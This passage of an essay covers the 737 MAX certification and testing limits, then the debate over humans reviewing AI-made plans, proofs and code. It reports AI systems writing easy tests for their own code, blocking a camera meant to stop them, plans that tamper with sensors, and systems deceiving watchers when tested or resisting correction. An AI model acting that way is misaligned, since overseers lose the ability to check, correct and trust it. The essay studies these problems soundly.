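MCAS also activates only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Pilots can interrupt it with their trim switches, and afterwards it can complete only what was left of the original movement. It cannot start again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. If both vanes gave the same false high reading, comparing them would reveal nothing. In that case, the old software could have moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees repeatedly, but the new software stops after a total of 2.5 degrees. It stops earlier if the stabilizer reaches a position where the pilots would start to run out of elevator.

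The FAA no longer accepted a design that needed pilots to react within four seconds. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Crews from American and foreign airlines, chosen to represent the pilots who would fly the aircraft, tried the changes in a simulator. Boeing measured how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up of the trim wheel and compared it with the force needed in flight.

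On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted the grounding order, on condition that airlines installed the changes and gave their pilots special training, which now covered MCAS. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), its staff would also inspect in person every 737 MAX built since the grounding before it could fly passengers.

### Could the first examination have succeeded?

The review found two design flaws that had played no part in the crashes. First, a fault in a single chip in the flight-control computer could send false commands to the stabilizer. This was extremely unlikely, but if it had happened, the pilots would have had to react in time. The aircraft's two computers now monitor each other and shut down such commands. Second, Boeing determined that some wires in the stabilizer's trim system were closer together than FAA rules allowed, and it separated or rerouted them.

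The wiring is good evidence that the first examination could have found more, because the rule already existed and an inspector can check a wire's position on a drawing. The Senate Commerce Committee's unsigned *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* argues that the original design of MCAS also broke existing rules. Its list benefits from hindsight, since the FAA had found the same design compliant in 2017. But the main danger was visible without hindsight. One of Boeing's authorized representatives had asked about a failure of a single vane in December 2015, and Boeing's tanker already used two sensors. The repair, too, relied on vanes and computers that every 737 MAX already carried.

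The first examiners could have found the faults in MCAS with a few good questions, but they might have missed the chip fault even if they had been diligent. The second group had flight data from two crashes, so they knew to concentrate on the stabilizer. They also had far more time for it than the FAA normally has for one system. Sixty thousand hours is about 30 years of work for one person, and a review on that scale would have taken all 24 engineers in the FAA office that supervised Boeing's certification unit more than a year.

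The 60,000 hours of work on the 737 MAX's flight controls did not remove hazards in other systems. The engine anti-ice system can overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The FAA (2026) required a redesign before it certified the smallest version, the MAX 7, in August 2026. According to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), the company will also install the new system on aircraft already in service. This hazard does not discredit the earlier review, which covered a different system, but passengers should not take a thorough examination of one system as an audit of the whole aircraft.

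### The 2020 act and Boeing's present powers

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses several reasons information about MCAS had not reached the right people. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The act also gives the FAA a say in who serves in a manufacturer's certification unit and prohibits interference with the unit's work.

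The MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, was the first airliner certified under the act's full requirements. The FAA approved it in October 2026, after what Boeing describes as tens of thousands of pages of documentation. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that the approval set deadlines for the rest of the family. Any 737 newly certificated from October 2027 must have better protection against false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must update their existing 737 MAX aircraft by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, in which the crew had to deal with several alarms at once.

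The act restricts delegation but does not end it. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authority of Boeing's certification unit for three years. It has also let Boeing issue *airworthiness certificates* again, a power the agency took away in 2019. Each certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate when it leaves the factory, whereas the MCAS fault was in the design that every aircraft shared.

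Boeing began to regain this power through an informal experiment. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) says the two found comparable production quality over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all aircraft of both types. The comparison was sensible because both sets of inspectors examined the same kinds of aircraft from the same factories, but it was much better at detecting common faults than rare ones. If Boeing's inspectors missed a dangerous fault in one of every 1,000 aircraft, they would still have an 82 percent chance of certifying 200 aircraft without missing any. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors.

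In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because of a mistake in assembling that aircraft. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included actions related to the accident and interference with safety officials' independence. If the FAA is right about the interference, the act's ban on it did not stop the kind of pressure that the JATR panel described in 2019.

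### A criminal case without a trial

The Justice Department had charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* explains that the case concerned what Boeing had told the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. Prosecutors at first agreed not to pursue the charge if Boeing paid a settlement and improved its compliance. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

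In May 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under the new deal Boeing would pay a fine of $243.6 million, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families, and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programs. Prosecutors argued that a jury might otherwise acquit the company. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, saying he had no power to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reports that the court declined in May to rehear the families' appeals.

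So no jury decided whether Boeing had deceived the FAA on purpose. The money may deter other manufacturers from withholding information, but about two-fifths of it is an investment in Boeing's own operations.

### Cases chosen because they failed

A skeptic could object that LTCM, the mortgage CDOs and the 737 MAX are famous because they ended badly, and that nobody holds an inquiry into a model that worked. If a thousand institutions relied on designs they had not audited and three suffered serious harm, a history of those three would make the practice look reckless even though it was nearly always harmless.

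Aviation provides strong evidence for this objection. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in every 5.8 million. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 16,000 years, on average, before being on a flight with a fatal accident. Passengers audit none of these aircraft, airlines audit very little of the design, and regulators leave much of the auditing to the manufacturers.

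Because of this objection, these cases cannot be used to estimate how often unaudited artifacts fail. They can still show how checks break down, and they include some comparisons with cases that went better. Some firms refused to lend to LTCM, the agencies were more careful with CDOs built from corporate debt, and Boeing's tanker had a safer version of MCAS. In each comparison, somebody handled much the same problem better, so the failures were not simply bad luck.

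The FAA drew too much from one success. It says it concluded from the safe landing the day before the Lion Air crash that an average crew with no prior knowledge of MCAS could work out the problem and handle it with existing procedures. But when it reached that conclusion, two crews had faced the fault and one had died, and one success in two attempts is compatible with almost any success rate.

### Three billion hours

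The accident rate also raises a puzzle, because nobody can prove by testing that a new airliner is as safe as airliners turn out to be. FAA standards require a catastrophic failure to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ times an hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT).

If testers see no failure, they can rule out any rate so high that they would almost certainly have seen one. At the usual 95 percent confidence, they rule out rates that would give a clean test less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is

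λ = 3/T.

Showing that the failure rate λ is no more than one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours without a failure. The FAA analyzed 4,000 hours of tests. Even if no failures had occurred in those hours, they would have shown only that failures were rarer than about one in 1,300 hours. According to Boeing, airlines had received nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would need about 400 years to reach three billion hours.

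In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to software on which lives depend, and concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates. Bev Littlewood of City University in London and Lorenzo Strigini of Italy's National Research Council separately reached the same conclusion that year. Flight tests are more informative than the formula implies when pilots deliberately seek out dangerous conditions, such as stalls, but less informative about conditions that nobody has thought to test.

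Engineers can try to get around the problem by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure rates. If each of two vanes gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both vanes, such as ice or a faulty repair procedure. Then they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli warned that separately written programs might also fail together. The assumption of independence is as important here as it was for a pool of mortgages, and just as hard to test when joint failures are rare.

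Prior evidence about the design can help a great deal. An examiner who has no idea how often a system fails, and treats every rate as equally plausible, should put the chance of another T hours without a failure at only 50 percent after seeing T hours without one. After the same T hours, an examiner with good reason to be 90 percent sure that the system contains no dangerous fault can put that chance at 97 percent or higher. This holds whatever the failure rate would be if there is a fault, because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes rare failures probably won't cause one in the next T hours.

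The second examiner has to get the 90 percent figure from something other than the test. If the correct figure is 50 percent, the guarantee drops from 97 percent to 83 percent.

### What regulators judge instead

Downer (2024) starts from the same difficulty in *Rational Accidents*. He argues that undetectable errors can remain after even the most rigorous assessment, because engineering tests and models have inherent limits. If engineers relied on those assessments alone, they should not be able to achieve the reliability that airliners have.

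He answers that regulators judge the people and processes behind an aircraft more than the aircraft, and that its reliability comes mainly from experience. Manufacturers make small changes to long-serving designs, and investigators study every crash so that the next version can avoid its cause. Much of the evidence that a new airliner is reliable therefore comes from its predecessors' record. Nobody has tested the new aircraft for three billion hours, but many of its parts and procedures have held up over tens of millions of hours, in conditions no test program would have included.

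The 737 MAX only appears to be a counterexample. It was derived from a long-used design, and many of its parts had long records, but the record of its angle-of-attack vanes came from aircraft without MCAS. On the 737 NG, a false vane reading could cause misleading alarms, but there was no MCAS to push the nose down in response. Once Boeing connected the vanes to MCAS, the old record still showed how often they broke, but not what would happen when one did.

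Downer's account fits this case if the size of a change depends on what a failure can now do rather than on how many parts are new. This test risks being circular, because a defender of the account could always decide after a crash that the change had been large. In this case, however, there is evidence from well before the crashes. In 2013, Boeing employees chose to present MCAS as part of an older system because a new function might mean more certification work. That description made a new function look like a small change, which would mislead a regulator who relied on the older system's record.

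The crashes also show how learning from accidents can fail. The investigation worked, since the FAA had the Lion Air flight data within a week and quickly identified MCAS's role, but officials then let the aircraft fly with the fault still in it. An investigation comes too late for the people on the first flight, and it protects later passengers only if somebody with authority acts on the findings.

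Examining the machine is still useful, even if Downer's argument is right. The FAA and Boeing found the chip fault and the wiring fault without a crash revealing either one. Judgments about people can also fail. The FAA trusted Boeing's representatives on the assumption that they could speak freely, but several could not. An examiner who had looked directly at MCAS would not have needed to know anything about Boeing's culture.

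Downer thinks aviation's practices transfer to other technologies much less well than people believe, and that understanding why airliners don't crash should make us doubt the safety of other supposedly ultra-reliable systems. This follows from his explanation of airliner safety, because thousands of similar airliners fly every day and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and the flight data. A nuclear reactor may share its design with only a few others, and a series of meltdowns would be an unacceptable way to learn about its flaws. The CPDOs that the Australian councils bought in 2006 had even less history behind them, because the first ones had appeared only that year. S&P's long record with corporate bonds could give its rating authority, but the notes had no record of their own.

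## The argument over reviewing AI-proposed plans, 2014 to 2026

A plan invented by an AI system may have no similar predecessor with a track record, so people would have to judge the plan itself. Under one old proposal for doing this safely, the system would only propose plans, such as a design for a drug, a power grid or a tax reform, and no one would carry them out until human reviewers had read and approved them.

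The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined several forms of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about controlling machines far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had remarked in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that someone proposed it every now and then. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found considerable challenges even with a machine that could only answer questions.

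### Oracles, genies and tools

*Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, lists Bostrom's categories. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for another. A *sovereign* acts on its own, possibly in pursuit of distant goals. A genie or a sovereign could have a preview function, which describes what it will do before it acts. A person who has to approve every preview is in much the same position as someone who asks an oracle for a plan.

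Bostrom thought an oracle could be useful even if its goals differed from its owner's. The owner could ask only for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, or put the same question to several oracles and compare their answers.

Bostrom was skeptical that a mere *tool* would be safe. *Superintelligence 16*, a later discussion in the same reading group, quotes his definition of a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". A route planner is a simple example. To solve hard problems, though, a tool has to search through a huge number of possible solutions, and it may find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, researchers had a computer search for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The search produced one without a component they considered essential, and at first they concluded that it should not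 work. It worked because the tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, picking up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The researchers had the complete design, but nothing in it showed that the circuit would fail if somebody moved those computers.

Some members of the reading group still thought a tool would be safer than an agent, because it does nothing until someone uses it. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives a reason to doubt that this would last. Somebody will ask the tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and a short program that repeats the request and carries out each answer turns the tool into an agent. The reading group also discussed that an organization might do this because people may be slower and scarcer than software, so dropping human review could let it work faster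 than one that keeps it.

### How an approved plan takes effect

Suppose an AI system proposes a cheaper way to treat a city's drinking water. The system cannot build a plant or open a valve, but once reviewers approve the plan, engineers and contractors will do both. If the new treatment slowly corrodes old lead pipes, residents will get just as ill as if the system had run the plant itself. The review protects them only if a reviewer thinks of the pipes, because testing the water as it leaves the plant won't reveal the problem.

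Human approval therefore removes the dangers that reviewers can foresee and leaves the rest. If a plan is close to what reviewers already know, they may foresee nearly all of its dangers. The dispute is about plans that are valuable because they go beyond what people know.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known pessimistic argument is item 30 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. It concerns a "pivotal act", his term for an action powerful enough to stop anyone from building such an AI. People would ask a machine to plan one only if they could not do it themselves, so the machine must have worked out something they do not know, at least that its planned actions would lead to the result they want. Yudkowsky infers that people cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything else the plan would do, because if they could, the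 machine would be much weaker than humans in that field. He concludes that no plan is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first.

The argument is weakest where it infers that people who could not find a plan also could not check it. Many people can follow every line of a mathematical proof they could never have discovered. Yudkowsky answers this in item 36 by imagining showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics they have not discovered. Readers can follow a proof because it uses rules they already accept. A plan that depended on unknown facts about chemistry or human psychology would be more like the air conditioner.

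Yudkowsky also asks reviewers to foresee all of a plan's effects, which nobody can do for a new bridge. Reviewers need to rule out only the unacceptable effects, but they still have to understand how the plan works well enough to know where such effects might arise.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He shares much of Yudkowsky's fear and thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will permanently take control from humanity. But he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. If he is right, reviewers could judge a long series of modest plans instead of having to approve a single incomprehensible one, although they would also have to consider the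 combined effect of the series.

### The diamond in the vault

Reviewers who cannot follow a plan's steps might judge it by its predicted results instead. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show how this could go wrong. They imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that its owner needs an AI system to operate them. The system includes a predictor, which generates video of what the vault's camera would show after a given series of actions. People say which predicted videos look good, and the system then searches for actions that lead to videos of that kind.

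Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the reviewer can judge them only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce as good a video as one that keeps the diamond safe, and nothing in the search favors the safe plan.

The owner could install more cameras, and Christiano and colleagues think that several independent sensors are a sensible precaution. But they do not want to depend on this precaution, because a more sophisticated plan might fool every sensor. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

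They would rather get the answer from the predictor. If the camera shows a diamond only because someone has tampered with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, so the information must be somewhere in its calculations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a system to report such information honestly.

An obvious method is to add a component, called a reporter, that answers questions about what is happening in the vault, and to train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the predictor has computed into human terms, while the other reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner most needs help. If the people who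 supply the training answers ever make a mistake, training will favor the reporter that repeats it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach. Researchers would try to identify the usual reason the predictor forecasts that a diamond will be visible, and flag any case where it makes that forecast for a different reason. A reviewer could then tell that something unusual was happening without understanding the trick.

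The vault is a thought experiment, and its inventors look for methods that would work in the worst case. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that the problem had been surprisingly hard to find in real systems. His team had compared how well language models could recognize flaws in their own answers with how readily they pointed those flaws out. The gap was small, but it worried him that it did not shrink as the models grew. The models of 2022 were also much weaker than those of 2026.

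### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano also objects more generally that item 30 conflicts with practical experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." *Verification* here means establishing that a proposed answer, design or plan is correct or safe. Leike agrees, arguing that shoppers can compare telephones they could never build, and spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that a solved sudoku is trivial to check, and that anyone can quickly see whether a large website works even if a team of engineers took years to write it.

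The website example covers only ordinary performance. A visitor can see that the pages load, but not that the site is secure against every attacker. Airlines could likewise see that the 737 MAX flew well with both angle-of-attack vanes working, but not what would happen if one failed.

Leike's most detailed evidence comes from an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which two committees judged the same papers. Writing such a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, by his estimate, and reviewing it takes about 12 in total, yet the committees agreed on 77 percent of their decisions to accept or reject. But they would have agreed 62.5 percent of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also does not show that the committees were right, since the banks in the Totem survey agreed closely about the value of CDOs too.

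John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, challenged the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks many people get this intuition from a class of problems that computer scientists call NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the task of producing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

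Several commenters thought the example proved little, because a customer who wants a program that stops does not need a method that works for every program. The customer can reject any program that is hard to judge and ask for a simpler one. That is a good policy for reviewing plans if the simpler plans are good enough and reviewers can tell when they don't understand something. They may not be able to tell when a flaw is well hidden, because the plan may still look clear.

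The discussion then turned to makers who try to fool the checker. One participant argued that reviewing scientific papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Another replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that someone who delegates work needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. This lower standard is enough if the fear of getting caught deters the maker or if an undetected flaw does limited damage, but not for a plan that could cause an irreversible disaster.

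The same exchange produced a useful distinction between confirming that a flaw exists and confirming that none does. If somebody claims that a program has a security hole, a reviewer can usually confirm it, or the claimant can demonstrate it by breaking in. To confirm that the program has no holes, a reviewer has to rule out every possible one. Christiano's experience of research and development is strongest on the first kind of question, but approving a plan usually involves the second.

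Leike accepts part of this, saying that inputs designed to fool a checker may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this would not look for it. Reviewers who are afraid to run a piece of code may find it easier to write their own version than to find the flaw in someone else's.

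In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that honest work is often hard to check too. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the carpet, he would find faults that he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix these faults because buyers do not know to look for them. He expects AI-made research to have similar faults because the people who commission it will not know what to look for either. Leike himself describes a similar market in nutritional supplements, where buyers cannot test the products without expensive laboratory equipment and many products do not contain what their labels promise.

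One commenter said that when he looked more closely at popular products, he mostly found clever features he hadn't known about. Wentworth's refrigerator presumably keeps food cold despite its faults. His argument gives good reason to expect mediocre plans whose faults nobody notices, but the danger depends on how much damage those faults could do. The difficulty of evaluation also varies with the type of work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of AI safety research are much easier to evaluate than others.

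### AI systems that help reviewers

If confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, another AI system could look for flaws and leave people to confirm them. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagines a language model that has written an entire code base. People would miss many subtle bugs in it, but if a second model pointed to a possible bug, they could judge much more easily whether it was real. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people who were given a model's criticisms found 50 percent more flaws. Leike hoped to repeat the process, with AI-assisted reviewers training better systems that would then assist with harder reviews. He needed this to work only until AI systems could do most of the research on how to control their successors.

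A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post asked how the review would ever end, since the assistant reports a problem, people fix it, and the assistant looks again. When it reports no more problems, people still need a reason to believe that none are left. If an assistant has a 90 percent chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, it has about a 12 percent chance of finding all 20 flaws in a plan. The plan is still much better after the review, which may be enough for a website but not for an airliner.

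In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If a plan has six stages and each could go ten ways, a judge without a debate would have to consider a million possible futures. In a debate, the critic picks the future it considers most damaging, the defender responds, and the judge follows only that line of argument. This makes very large questions manageable if the critic can find the worst future and the judge can recognize it.

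Critics may not always be able to find the flaw in a plan. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments with so many steps that an honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step is at fault. The buyer of a CDO faces a similar difficulty if the seller has secretly put bad assets into it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids the problem under certain mathematical assumptions, which real plans may or may not satisfy.

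Yudkowsky also objects, in item 35, that sufficiently intelligent systems would cooperate with one another instead of exposing one another's tricks. His objection assumes systems far more capable than the ones that would first assist reviewers. A more ordinary danger is that two systems trained on similar data may overlook the same flaw without cooperating.

### The plan that looks best

Honest review can also go wrong because of how people choose among plans. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is probably high partly by luck.

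Banks exploited this effect when they adjusted CDOs until the rating software gave the grades they wanted, but a system that writes plans can produce it without intending to deceive anyone. If the plans are all equally good and reviewers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-rated of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2.

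By itself, this effect is no reason to stop comparing plans. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner among 1,000 will score about 4.6 points above average, and about half of that, 2.3 points, will be real. The winner among 10 will really be only about 1.1 points better than average, so the wider search finds a better plan even though its score overstates its value by more.

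Smith and Winkler propose discounting each estimate according to how unreliable it is. For example, a familiar type of plan might score 2 points above average, with a typical error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one might score 3, with a typical error of 2. If true values vary by 1 point, as before, the familiar plan's expected value is 1.6 (2 ÷ 1.25) and the unfamiliar plan's is only 0.6 (3 ÷ 5). Reviewers who choose by raw score will pick the wrong one. To make the correction, they need to know how large their errors are, and they are least likely to know this for plans unlike any they have seen before.

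Rare and serious flaws are worse than random errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 includes a shortcut that causes great harm but makes the plan look better than any sound one. Reviewers who choose from 10 plans have about a 1 percent chance of picking a harmful one. If they choose from 1,000, the chance is 63 percent. Discounting the plans for typical errors will not protect reviewers from these flaws.

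Developers also train AI systems on human approval, which repeats this selection many times. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier discussion of Leike's plan to have AI do safety research, called this the main problem with the plan. Training a system to produce research that looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Another participant thought it was very unclear how serious the problem would be. That probably depends on how hard developers train against the same reviewers and how often those reviewers make the same kind of mistake.

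### Rewarding only what reviewers understand

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to change what training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns from the total reward that follows each action:

credit for step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. (The formula leaves out the discount that developers often apply to later rewards.) A system can therefore learn to take a strange early step because it makes a trick possible ten steps later, even if no reviewer would have understood the step's purpose.

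Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed an alternative in *MONA* (2025), whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval":

credit for step t = r(t) + a(t)

The new term, a(t), is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step is likely to be later. What actually happens later does not affect the credit for the step, so a system gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer does not understand.

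In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that its code would pass. In a simpler experiment, the system moved boxes on a small grid, and a camera was supposed to stop it after it delivered one box. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and deliver more boxes. MONA prevented both strategies.

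Under MONA, a system gets no credit for a step that would help for reasons the overseer cannot foresee, so it may never learn to take it. This is the trade-off in item 30, and the developers in this case chose plans that people understand. The loss may be small for plans only a little beyond what people could devise themselves. Yudkowsky would say that such plans are too weak to save the world, and Christiano that many of them together could be enough. MONA also does not stop a system from misleading the overseer within a single step, so it still depends on good reviewers.

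### MCAS as an example in the AI debate

The 737 MAX has entered the AI debate mainly as an example of a machine that resists correction. A *corrigible* system lets people correct it and helps them do so. In *Boeing 737 MAX MCAS as an agent corrigibility failure*, forum contributor Shmi describes MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as fighting the pilots for control. He concedes that MCAS was too simple to resist a software update from its programmers, but points out that many systems check the security of updates before installing them. If such a system also rejected any code that conflicted with its purpose, nobody could correct it. One commenter in a later forum thread seeking real cases, *What are some good examples of incorrigibility*, called MCAS the best example so far.

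MCAS is a good example of how a machine can overpower people without hostility. The comparison goes too far if it suggests that MCAS had a will of its own, because the software did what Boeing had designed it to do. Shmi's example is also about a machine in operation. The FAA's earlier review of the aircraft is more relevant to the proposal to let people review AI-made plans, because the FAA approved the aircraft based on a description that left out what mattered most.

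### Questioning people and rerunning machines

Reviewers have some powers over human makers that they lack over AI systems. A court can compel people to testify, compare what they said with what they knew, and punish them if they lied. Jagot did much of this with ABN Amro. LTCM's partners had staked their own fortunes on their models, but an AI system has no savings or career to lose. Its explanation of a plan may not describe how it produced the plan. A court can still punish the company that built the system or the institution that used it, though neither may have known about the fault. But punishment did not work very well on people either, since many CDO traders expected to collect their bonuses and leave long before any losses appeared.

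Human designers may also be easier to understand than AI systems. Reviewers know from their own experience how tired, hurried or ambitious people go wrong. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to think in completely alien ways, which would make their errors hard to anticipate. Christiano thinks this is very unclear, because AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting what humans write.

Reviewers can, however, test an AI system in ways that no human maker would put up with. They can ask it for the same plan 1,000 times, change one detail of the request and see what else changes, or have fresh copies look for flaws in the plan without telling them where it came from. S&P could not have repeatedly asked ABN Amro's bankers for the true volatility figure and got a fresh answer each time, because the bankers would have remembered what they said before. Developers can also inspect a system's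 internal calculations, although they understand them only partly.

Institutions can test their reviewers too. Leike describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately make some of an AI system's answers worse and measure how often people notice. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted flaws, the institution knows they catch roughly 90 percent of flaws of that kind, but it learns little about the kinds nobody thought to plant.

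Copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so a hundred of them may approve a plan for the same bad reason. Tests lose much of their value if the system can recognize them. Yudkowsky warns in item 31 that a sufficiently aware system could choose its visible behavior to deceive the people watching it, including about how capable it is. Passing many tests would then show only how the system behaves when it expects to be checked.

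## How AI-made code, proofs and designs are checked, 2024 to 2026

In practice, the first problem has been the quantity of AI output, although writers who debated AI-made plans worried mostly about plans too clever for people to follow. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before it goes beyond what experts can understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three-quarters of the companies' new code.

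The strongest check on AI-made code, proofs and designs is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, because it covers every case. Tests cover only the cases somebody runs, and human review covers only what the reviewer reads carefully. Outside audits usually examine the company that built an AI system, not the code or design the system produced.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results and include solutions to hundreds of open questions. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

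Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. To use Lean, somebody first writes the claim as a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition. A small program then accepts each step of the proof only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If the program works properly and accepts every step, the formal statement is true, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it, so a mathematician can rely on it without reading the proof.

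Lean can check a proof, but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 when working with them. It will therefore accept a proof that some natural number equals itself minus one, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Experienced users know this convention, but a research result can depend on dozens of definitions, any of which might differ slightly from the usual meaning. An author can also write contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept the theorem even though it applied to nothing. Likewise, even a complete proof for the VIPER microchip could not have shown that its specification was right.

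People therefore still have to read the formal statements. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten earlier results with Lean proofs in a 249-page document. A blog post by the company noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), points out that a reader who trusts the Lean check has only twelve formal statements to examine. That reader must still know the field well enough to notice a wrong definition, and should be independent of the company that produced the results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped to formalize the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness, so outsiders need to check a translation that OpenAI helped to write.

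Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Errors in the unchecked manuscripts

More than half of the October results had no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. It says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A Lean proof would have exposed the sign error before publication, because Lean would have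 rejected the faulty step.

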